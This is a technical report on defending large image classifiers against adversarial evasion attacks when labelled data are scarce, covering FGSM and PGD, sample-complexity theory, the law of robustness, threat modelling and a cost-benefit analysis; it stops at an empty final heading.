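# Hardening large machine-learning models against adversarial inputs when training data are scarce

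## Adversarial inputs, large models and small datasets

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered to make the model get it wrong, without changing the input's true label. In the textbook case, an attacker changes every pixel in a photograph of a stop sign by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels it "speed limit". Such attacks are older than modern image recognition. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists demonstrations against spam filters from 2004, and it credits two research groups with independently finding in 2013 that an attacker can compute such alterations for a neural network from the network's own gradients.

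Security researchers call attacks that use adversarial inputs evasion, because they happen after the model has been trained. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the trained model is faulty. Poisoning requires different defences, and this report does not cover it.

Some defences against evasion work fairly well on research benchmarks, which supply tens of thousands of labelled images or more. A hospital, factory or bank may have only a few hundred relevant labelled images to use in protecting a model with tens of millions of parameters.

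### Threat models, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

No model resists every conceivable alteration to its input, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works without them. A black-box attacker can query the model and observe its answers, or can build the alteration on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. Black-box attacks are closer to what most real attackers can do, but researchers mostly test with white-box attacks because, as NIST explains, the aim is to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

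Studies usually limit what the attacker may change with a perturbation budget, written ε. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most eight steps. The altered input x′ must satisfy ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original input and ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Some studies instead limit the ℓ2 norm, which measures the overall length of the change. The budget must be small for the test to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which nobody could classify.

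Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker alters each one within the budget. Under the strict definition in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the model fails on an input x with label y if it assigns any x′ within the budget to a class other than y.

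Testers cannot check that by trying every possible image. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or unchanged), which makes about 10^3,780 candidate images. Instead, they run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses some failures, so the robust accuracy measured on those inputs is too high, never too low.

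That image size is the format of CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark in this field. Krizhevsky's page *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. Most of the headline results on robustness therefore come from a dataset ten to a hundred times larger than those available to a defender with scarce data.

### Why tiny changes add up

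*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only multiplication to explain why a change of 3% per pixel can affect even a classifier that copes well with blur and bad lighting.

Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is above or below zero. Give it the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker wants to push the score up, and may move each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. So the attacker raises the values that have positive weights and lowers the values that have negative ones. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.031, about 0.0003, to the score. All 3,072 together add

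3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored −0.9, which was comfortably in the negative class, is now in the positive one.

Random noise of the same size barely moves the score. If each value goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attacker moves the score 55 times as far by choosing the direction of each change. In general the attacker can move the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the budget per pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with n, so the attacker can move the score further on an image with more pixels, as long as the weights do not shrink to match.

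Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough near a typical input for the same arithmetic to apply, since designers favour components that are easy to optimise and those tend to be nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by tracing how a network's output changes along a straight line from an input to its altered version. The input and its altered version did not lie on the same linear piece of the network, and the output bent more often along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The worked example still explains why high-dimensional inputs are dangerous, but it is probably only a partial explanation for deep networks. The bends also give an attacker a reason to proceed in small steps.

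### From one step to many

Training a network means computing how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, changes as each weight changes, and then adjusting the weights to lower it. An attacker can use the same machinery the other way round: hold the weights fixed, compute how the loss changes as each pixel changes, and adjust the pixels to raise it. The one-step version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is

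x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where L is the loss, θ stands for the weights, y is the true label, and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the input. Only the sign of the gradient matters. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes the loss rise. On a two-class linear model this is exactly the attack in the worked example, and no other attack within the budget does better.

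The fast gradient sign method needs one backward pass through the network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable, and caused a neural network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped. The error rate under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

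Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single jump with a series of small steps:

1. Random start: pick a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Step: compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Projection: return any pixel that has strayed outside the budget to the edge of it, then go back to step 2.

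With a step size of 2/255, one update reads

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + (2/255) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Follow a single pixel whose original value is 100, with a budget of 8/255. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive: it moves to 107. If the gradient is positive again, the step takes it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient has changed sign in the meantime, because thousands of other pixels have moved too, it goes to 105 instead. FGSM would have sent it straight to 108 or 92 on the strength of one gradient, measured at the original image. The chance to change course is the whole benefit of PGD, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

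Most defences against such attacks fall into a few families. Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to generate new altered inputs throughout training, and trains the model on them. Input preprocessing transforms or cleans each input before it reaches the classifier, to try to destroy the perturbation. Certified robustness means proving mathematically that no change to a given input within the budget alters the model's answer.

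Mądry and colleagues formulate adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which training finds the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has maximised the loss on each input. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 results have since been surpassed, but they illustrate well how much robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. The table gives the accuracy of one adversarially trained network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and PGD steps of 2/255.

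| Attack | What the attacker has | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One step (FGSM) | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second network with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Testing this network only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by ten points, and testing it only with attacks built on an ordinarily trained copy would have made it look almost immune. Its clean accuracy, shown in the first row, is also lower than the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training.

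Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept reaching about the same loss. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. Comparisons now generally rely on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published from 2018 to 2024 and evaluated with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. Even on this heavily studied small-image problem, with 50,000 training images to start from, the most robust model misclassifies about a quarter of the test set under attack.

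### Large models and three kinds of scarcity

"Large" here means large relative to the training data. The models have roughly 10 to 100 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and their owners have between a few hundred and a few thousand labelled examples. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this situation in image models with 5 to 90 million parameters and names medical imaging and aerospace as typical uses. One of its mid-sized models is ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25 to 30 million parameters. With 1,000 training images, it has at least 25,000 parameters per image.

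Datasets of this size are common in medicine. Half of the 80 studies reviewed in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound* (Laçi, Sevrani and Iqbal, 2025) used between 1,000 and 10,000 images.

Industrial inspection datasets can be much larger in total but still contain few real defects. For *ISP-AD*, Krassnig and Gruber (2025) collected 312,674 fault-free image patches from a screen-printing line, which they believe makes it the largest public dataset of its type. It contains only 711 real defects, so they added 245,664 synthetic ones.

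Fraud detection is similar. One of the public datasets in *FraudBench* by Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) holds 284,807 card transactions, of which fewer than 500 (0.17%) are fraudulent. The benchmark uses a tenth of the records and trains on 60% of those, which leaves about 30 frauds to learn from. A model that approved every transaction would have 99.83% clean accuracy, so the benchmark uses a measure that focuses on the rare class. The definitions above also fit fraud poorly. An attacker can choose the amount of a transaction but cannot edit a credit bureau's records, so using one budget for every field makes little sense. Many banks also use ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradient for PGD to follow, so testers have to use black-box attacks.

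These cases differ in what is scarce, and the difference decides which remedies are open.

Training data can be scarce because few of the available images are labelled. Laçi and colleagues cite the lack of specialists to do the labelling as one of the two main obstacles in medical imaging. A hospital in this position may have a useful archive of unlabelled scans.

Sometimes few examples of any kind exist, because the disease is rare, the production line is new, or the factory makes few defective parts. There is no archive to draw on, so more labelling would not help. An enormous dataset can still fall into this group for the one class that matters, as the 711 defects show.

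Defenders have few examples of real attacks because they have rarely caught any. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain, among which researchers identified 100 adversarial inputs. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used gradients. This shortage does not prevent adversarial training, because defenders can generate as many attacks as they like by running PGD against their own model. However, they lack evidence that these generated attacks resemble future real ones.

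A model that copes with the ordinary variation in a small dataset may still have no resistance to attack, since rare cases such as an unusual fraud or defect are not in themselves adversarial inputs. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four compact models from scratch on seven medical image datasets, with 50 images per class. They tested the models against everyday damage, such as blur, noise and compression, and against attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The most robust model in relative terms kept 96% of its clean score under everyday damage and 30% under PGD attack. The model with the best clean results kept 92% and 18%, respectively.

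These models each had fewer than a million parameters and no defence. The study did not train any on plentiful data for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the collapse comes from scarcity. Models given ordinary training on large datasets are also vulnerable. Schmidt and colleagues provide a stronger, theoretical reason to blame scarcity. They proved that, even in a very simple setting, learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate.

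## Why robustness needs more data than accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues studied a classification problem simple enough that they could calculate how many examples it requires. Each input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each entry, so the two classes scatter around opposite centres, θ and −θ. The vector θ is unknown and has Euclidean length √d, so its entries typically have size 1. The learner must produce a classifier from n labelled examples.

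### Two Gaussian classes

A simple method works well here. It multiplies each example by its label, so that the products all scatter around θ, and then averages them. The average, w, is an estimate of θ and serves as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

If inputs have 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, and the noise has σ = 4.8, the noise in any single value is almost five times as large as the signal, so no single value reveals much about the class. But the score combines all 3,072 values. Even if w comes from just one example, the signal contributes about 3,072 to the score of a new input, while the noise mostly cancels and typically adds or subtracts about 1,300. The score therefore has the right sign 99% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues proved more generally that, with high probability, a single example gives at least 99% clean accuracy as long as σ is no more than a constant times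 d^(1/4).

Now suppose an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 0.25. This budget is relative to class centres with entries of about 1, so it is not comparable with 8/255 of a pixel's range. The best attack on a linear classifier lowers its score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w. With a perfect estimate of θ, those absolute values would average about 1. An estimate from one example is mostly noise, and they average 3.9. The attack therefore removes 0.25 × 3.9 × 3,072, or about 3,000, from a signal of 3,072, which leaves robust accuracy at about 50%, no better than guessing.

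More examples help because averaging n of them divides the noise in w by √n. The attacker loses the upper hand roughly when ε·σ/√n drops below 1, so n has to be at least about ε²σ². At the highest noise level for which one example still gives good clean accuracy, σ² is proportional to √d, and the requirement becomes

n ≈ constant × ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging this many examples is enough for 99% robust accuracy with budgets up to 0.25. For budgets below d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.

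Under the formula, robustness needs more training examples as images get larger. A common input size for image classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 values. That is 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, so √d is 7 times as large. The table shows results calculated directly for this model with ε = 0.25. The noise is higher for the larger image so that one example still gives 99% clean accuracy.

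| | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise σ | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Clean accuracy from one example | 99% | 99% |
| Robust accuracy from one example | about 50% | below 0.1% |
| Examples for about 50% robust accuracy | 1 | 7 |
| Examples for 99% robust accuracy | 5 | 14 |

The break-even point moves by the full factor of 7. The number of examples needed to reach 99% grows more slowly at these sizes, because the formula describes the trend for very large d.

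### Why a cleverer algorithm does not help

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method can reduce the number of examples needed by more than a factor of log d.

Their argument is about what the learner can know. Suppose θ is itself random, with entries drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. After n examples, the learner's knowledge of θ amounts to a best guess m, with symmetric uncertainty around it. When n is small compared with σ², this guess stays close to zero: a typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d entries is bigger by a factor of about √(2 log d). If even the largest entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can afford to subtract m from every input in class +1 and add it to every input in class −1. Given everything the learner has seen, the two classes now have exactly the same distribution, centred on zero. Whatever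 classifier the learner picks, it will be wrong about half the time. This happens whenever

n ≤ constant × ε²√d / log d.

The proof holds regardless of the learner's computing power or the type of model. The attacker does not need to see the classifier, because one fixed perturbation per class is enough.

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows, but its constants are far too loose for a defender to use in planning. For the larger image in the table, the lower bound is about a tenth of an example, which doesn't rule out any training-set size. The theorem also assumes that θ could point in any direction. A learner who already knows which centres are plausible can manage with fewer examples, and Schmidt and colleagues suggested that building more prior information into models might make them more robust.

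Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) refined this result in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, finding the best achievable rate for the same model. The excess robust error (the error above the unavoidable minimum) shrinks in proportion to d/n, so halving it takes twice as many examples. It also falls steeply as the classes become better separated relative to the attack. Their result covers attack budgets in any ℓp norm, including ℓ2, as well as per-value limits.

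The gap can be larger outside such simplified models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the sample complexity of adversarial learning can be arbitrarily large relative to that of ordinary learning. It also gives a case where the gap disappears if the model only has to withstand most perturbations within the budget instead of all of them. This weaker requirement is useful against random damage but less so against a white-box attacker, who will look for the perturbations that still work.

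### When the data make it easy

The amount of extra data depends heavily on what the inputs look like. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, in which every input value is either +1 or −1. Each class has its own pattern of values, and each value in an example is slightly more likely than not to match the pattern for its class. They set this probability so that one example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy.

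As before, a linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand attack. But here the defender can round each input value to +1 or −1. If the attacker pushes a value from +1 down to 0.1, thresholding at zero restores it to +1. For any ε below 1, thresholding recovers the original input exactly, so the classifier learned from one example is as accurate under attack as without it.

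MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so thresholding the pixels should reduce the data needed for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small network with fixed thresholds and needed far fewer training images for the same robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs use the full range of shades, the thresholds made no significant difference. Medical scans and photographs of machine parts are presumably more like CIFAR-10 in this respect, so thresholding is unlikely to help much with them. Success on MNIST is also weak evidence that a defence will work on other images.

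### What happens on real images

The theorem assumes that the data come from two Gaussian distributions, so it cannot be used to calculate how many real photographs a defender needs. Schmidt and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in experiments. They adversarially trained a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It classified nearly all the training images correctly even under attack. On test images, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47%.

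The network was evidently large enough to fit the data robustly, and the optimiser managed to find such a fit. What failed was generalisation: about 50 points of robust accuracy did not carry over to new images. Later models have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 75%, so 47% was never a hard ceiling. (With longer training, robust accuracy on new images can even fall, a problem called robust overfitting.)

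A large gap between training and test accuracy is consistent with a shortage of data, but it does not prove that more data would close the gap. To check, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on progressively larger, class-balanced subsets of three datasets. For each subset size, they kept the best result across several model sizes and training budgets. On all three datasets, a given level of robust accuracy required significantly more images than the same level of clean accuracy. The clearest case was SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 images of digits from house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

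Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They also concluded that robust models need more examples, that the number rises with the dimension of the input, and that some distributions are much harder than others. Most of the theory they reviewed relies on simple synthetic distributions, and most of the experiments use only images. The claim that robustness needs more data is therefore well supported, but nobody can yet calculate how many X-rays or transactions a particular defender would need.

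### What the number of parameters permits

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021), the best-known theoretical work on the subject, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit them at all. This suggests that a model with 25 million parameters is not necessarily too big for a defender with 2,000 images.

They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the model's output and the change in the input that causes it. If L is small, small perturbations can only have small effects. Classical theory holds that n parameters are generally enough to fit n data points. Bubeck and Sellke showed that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy points in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have

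L ≥ √(nd/p),

leaving out constants and logarithms. With p = n, L is at least √d. To bring L down to a constant, the model needs about n times d parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so its chance of matching n labels that vary at random is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p adjustable parameters offers roughly e^p different functions, again ignoring logarithms. If p is below nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits the labels.

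Take n = 2,000 images with d = 150,528 values each. Then nd is about 301 million.

| Parameters p | Smallest possible L, up to constants and logarithms |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 388 |
| 25.6 million (ResNet-50) | 3.4 |
| 301 million | 1 |

By this count, ResNet-50 is about twelve times too small, but the count is probably far too pessimistic because natural images occupy only part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke expect that an "effective dimension" should replace d. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, a standard collection of millions of photographs, but doubt how well such estimates suit their theorem. In their own calculation, they use a figure about a hundred times smaller than d. For 2,000 images, the two figures give requirements of 80,000 and roughly 3 million parameters, both well below the number ResNet-50 has.

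The required model size grows with the number of training examples, n, so the requirement is easier to meet with scarce data than with a large dataset. For all of ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had between 100 million and 1 billion. They called this comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, where they could check their reasoning against published experiments, they predicted 1 to 10 million parameters, and the robust networks had between 200,000 and 3 million.

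Having enough parameters does not make a model robust. Bubeck and Sellke showed that n(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit by storing every training image with its label and placing a smooth bump around each one. This function fits the training set perfectly and has a small L, but it outputs zero far from the stored images, so it is useless on a new image that resembles none of them. The law concerns the fit to the training set, not robust accuracy on new images.

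The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits them more closely than that noise justifies. A defender who stops training early enough is outside the law's scope.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the mathematical version of "smooth functions are nearly constant almost everywhere". Gaussian data satisfy it. The theorem also covers mixtures of distributions that each satisfy it, even if the mixture as a whole does not.
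- The weights are not astronomically large.
- Distance is Euclidean. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for budgets per pixel, but they did not prove it.

Compressing a large robust model into a small one does not avoid the law either. Training the small model to imitate the large one, known as distillation, provably improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor.

### What the 2026 results add

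Several papers in 2026 relaxed these assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* extends the law to inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks. The limit cannot simply be dropped for deeper networks, because Bubeck and Sellke had already built three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law.

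*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful result for classification. The Lipschitz constant L is an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by ten changes L without changing any answer. The paper instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. It proves that, under isoperimetry, a classifier with about as many parameters as training examples cannot both fit noisy data closely and have high class stability. Doing both requires on the order of nd parameters.

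They also proved a bound on the gap between training and test error on clean inputs, which tightens as stability rises. The bound explains how a very large model can avoid ordinary overfitting if it is stable, but it does not guarantee robust accuracy on new inputs. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks were more stable, up to a plateau. The CIFAR-10 networks were simple and had a test accuracy of about 50%, so the results are weak evidence about models used in practice. It remains open whether extra parameters are sufficient for stability as well as necessary. Earlier work had proved that they are sufficient for one theoretical type of network, but not for another.

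Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robust accuracy on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took a step towards solving it by showing that if a sufficiently smooth model fits noisy training labels too closely, its error under attack must be higher on new data than on the training set. Their main bounds apply to all bounded data distributions, but are weak at that level of generality. For the class of all smooth functions, L has to grow only in proportion to n^(1/d), a result that Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, had reached for ordinary training. For 2,000 images with 150,528 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.00005, barely above its value of 1 for a single image. When only functions with low error are considered, the bound does depend on the attacker's budget.

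These bounds do not include the number of parameters unless one adds assumptions about the data. The analysis by More and colleagues has no experiments and covers only squared error, which is not the usual loss for classifiers. So no theorem yet gives the model size needed to reach a given robust accuracy on new inputs.

### A test on 36 vision models

If both data and parameters matter, models with more of either should be harder to fool. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 existing image classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong once they are altered, averaged over six kinds of alteration. These included shifts in colour, geometric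 patterns laid over the image, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects.

| | Change in attack success rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times more training images, considered alone | −3.2 |
| Ten times more parameters, considered alone | −13.4 |
| Ten times more training images, at equal model size | −0.5 |
| Ten times more parameters, at equal dataset size | −12.5 |

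The upper two rows are hard to interpret because large models usually have large training sets. In this sample, the correlation between model size and training-set size was 0.59. The lower two rows come from a joint fit that separates the two effects, and almost all of the apparent benefit of more data is explained by model size.

The study tests something different from Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, so its result does not contradict theirs. Its alterations were not computed from the model's gradients and had no size limit. A network can classify photographs well with a coloured grid over them and still fail against PGD at 8/255. The 36 models also had no adversarial training, whereas Schmidt and colleagues gave the extra examples to networks that were being trained to resist attack. The smallest training set had 1.2 million images, so the study does not show what happens with 500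 to 5,000.

The joint fit also leaves a lot unexplained. For the largest version of DINOv2, a Meta model trained on 142 million curated, unlabelled images, the formula predicts an attack success rate of about 20%. The measured rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all the models. Two models with about 155 times as much training data came close but did no better. Zimmerli and colleagues concluded that curation matters more than volume. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from the others in its training method, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation.

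The study gives a defender choosing among existing models a reason to prefer a large one with well-chosen training data, at least against visible alterations. Its finding that larger models are more robust to such alterations is consistent with the law of robustness, but it does not test the law, which concerns the worst small perturbation.

### Data, size or computing cost

The remaining possible obstacle to robustness is computation. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) considers several reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, or the data are sufficient but the computation is intractable. It constructs tasks where the computation is intractable for a broad class of learning algorithms that work from statistical averages. It also argues that data are not the obstacle, because under standard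 assumptions a robust classifier, if one exists, can be found from relatively few examples. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) strengthens the case for computation as the obstacle by showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, some tasks have an efficient robust classifier but no feasible algorithm can find a useful one.

The disagreement with Schmidt and colleagues is mostly about what counts as "few" examples. The question in these papers is whether the number of examples needed grows polynomially or exponentially with the dimension d, so an extra factor of √d does not matter there. But it can decide whether a project with 2,000 images is possible.

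The intractable tasks were also constructed deliberately, and there is little evidence that image classification resembles them. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows that, with Gaussian data, an algorithm can learn robust classifiers in nearly the same running time as ordinary ones, although that time still rises steeply with the required accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network fit the training set robustly, so computation was not the limiting factor.

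Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training, but the amount is manageable on a small dataset. With ten PGD steps per update, as Schmidt and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. For the same network and image size, one pass over 2,000 images then takes as much as an ordinary pass over 22,000, which is less than half of CIFAR-10's training set. Larger images and larger networks need more.

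When a defender has a few thousand images and a model with tens of millions of parameters, most of the difficulty probably comes from the shortage of data. The model is likely big enough, and its size is a problem only because it can fit the training set, including the attacks, without learning anything that carries over to new inputs. The computation required limits how many settings the defender can try.

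Knowledge from elsewhere can make up for some of the missing data, an exception that Schmidt and colleagues left open. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved this possible in a setting close to theirs. The model is a simplified transformer that learns a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many related tasks, it approaches the lowest possible robust error on a new task as the number of examples grows, even though none of those examples has been attacked. A transformer with ordinary training cannot do this, even with unlimited data. But robustness still needs more examples than accuracy does. In one version of the problem, a single example is enough for clean prediction, while robust prediction takes on the order of √d examples.

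## Deciding which attacks to defend against

The attacker's budget, ε, helps determine how much data a defence needs. In Schmidt and colleagues' two-class model, the number of examples needed grows with ε², so a defender who can justify halving the assumed budget needs about a quarter as many. Someone with 2,000 labelled images should therefore work out which attacks are likely before training. Defending against attacks that never occur lowers clean accuracy without any benefit, and the model remains exposed if the defence targets the wrong attack.

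### Writing a threat model

A threat model for a deployed system should cover who can submit inputs, what they gain from a wrong answer, what they know, how often they can try, and what must stay unchanged for the attack to be worth making. Suppose a car insurer has 2,000 labelled photographs of damage. It has fine-tuned a public image model, meaning that it trained the model further on its own photographs, to decide which claims to pay automatically. Its threat model might look like this:

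| Question | The insurer's answer | Effect on the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can submit inputs? | Any policyholder, through an app | The insurer knows who sent each photograph and can investigate |
| What do they gain? | A payout of up to €3,000 | Lowering the limit for automatic payment makes attacks less profitable |
| What do they know? | Not the weights, but perhaps which public model the insurer started from | Tests should include attacks built on that public model |
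| How often can they try? | A few photographs per claim | Attacks that need hundreds of queries are unlikely, but attacks prepared elsewhere are not |
| What must stay unchanged? | The photograph must look ordinary if an adjuster checks it later | Small pixel changes matter more than a conspicuous sticker |

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI. Outsiders could not query the model in 48.1% of cases and could in 39.5%. Where outsiders have no access, the defender should put access controls ahead of robust training, because an attacker who breaks in usually has easier options than crafting adversarial inputs. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who wants to change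 a cancer diagnosis. Altering the medical record takes much less effort than computing a perturbation for the scan.

How much robustness a defender can expect depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Mądry and colleagues' network withstood attacks built on a copy of it much better than attacks built on the network itself. Full access is rare in practice. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, while 34.6% met the conditions for a black-box attack.

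However, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, as a defender with scarce data usually does, and an attacker may be able to download the same starting model. An attacker can also take apart a model that runs on a customer's computer. Outsiders did this to the antivirus company Cylance's product, recovering the list it used to recognise harmless software and inserting entries from it into malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable remedies in that case.

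Practice and research also differ in the number of queries. The table uses figures from Grosse and colleagues to compare how many queries practitioners allow with the minimum that 11 published black-box attacks needed. Another 19.1% of participants did not answer.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.5% | – |
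| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries, and about 29% of practitioners allow at least 100 queries. A limit on queries would stop many of these attacks, but it would not stop an attack prepared on another model.

Finally, the altered input must still achieve the attacker's goal. Malware has to run, and a phishing page has to persuade its victim, so Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked whether phishing pages that fool a detector also fool people. Researchers have made a printed sticker that disrupts face recognition when worn on a hat, but Raff and colleagues point out that any guard who sees it will know the wearer is hiding something.

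### When a robust model is worth its cost

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the defender pays for it on every ordinary input. Raff and colleagues weigh this cost against the benefit with a simple model. Let p be the share of inputs that are attacks, z the loss of clean accuracy, cₙ the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ the cost of an error that an attacker causes. They assume that every attack beats the undefended model, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The second assumption is too generous, but measured robust accuracy, R, can take its place. The robust model then pays off when

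cₐ · p · R > cₙ · (1 − p) · z.

The left side is the saving on attacks, and the right side is the cost of extra errors on ordinary inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's count has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, but its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. If errors on clean and attacked inputs are equally harmful, attacks would have to make up more than 7% of all inputs to justify using the robust model. If an error on an attacked input is 100 times as harmful, one attack in about 1,300 inputs is enough. A model trained on little data will probably lose more clean accuracy and gain less robustness, which raises both thresholds.

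Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies do not need robust models yet. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. To estimate p, the share of inputs that are attacks, they recommend carefully checking a random sample of live inputs by hand. If 1,000 inputs contain no attacks, p is probably below 0.3%. That limit is still above one in 1,300, so an audit of this size cannot settle whether a robust model is needed where attacks are very costly. p can also rise quickly, because a fraudster who finds a working attack will repeat it.

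### How attackers get past real systems

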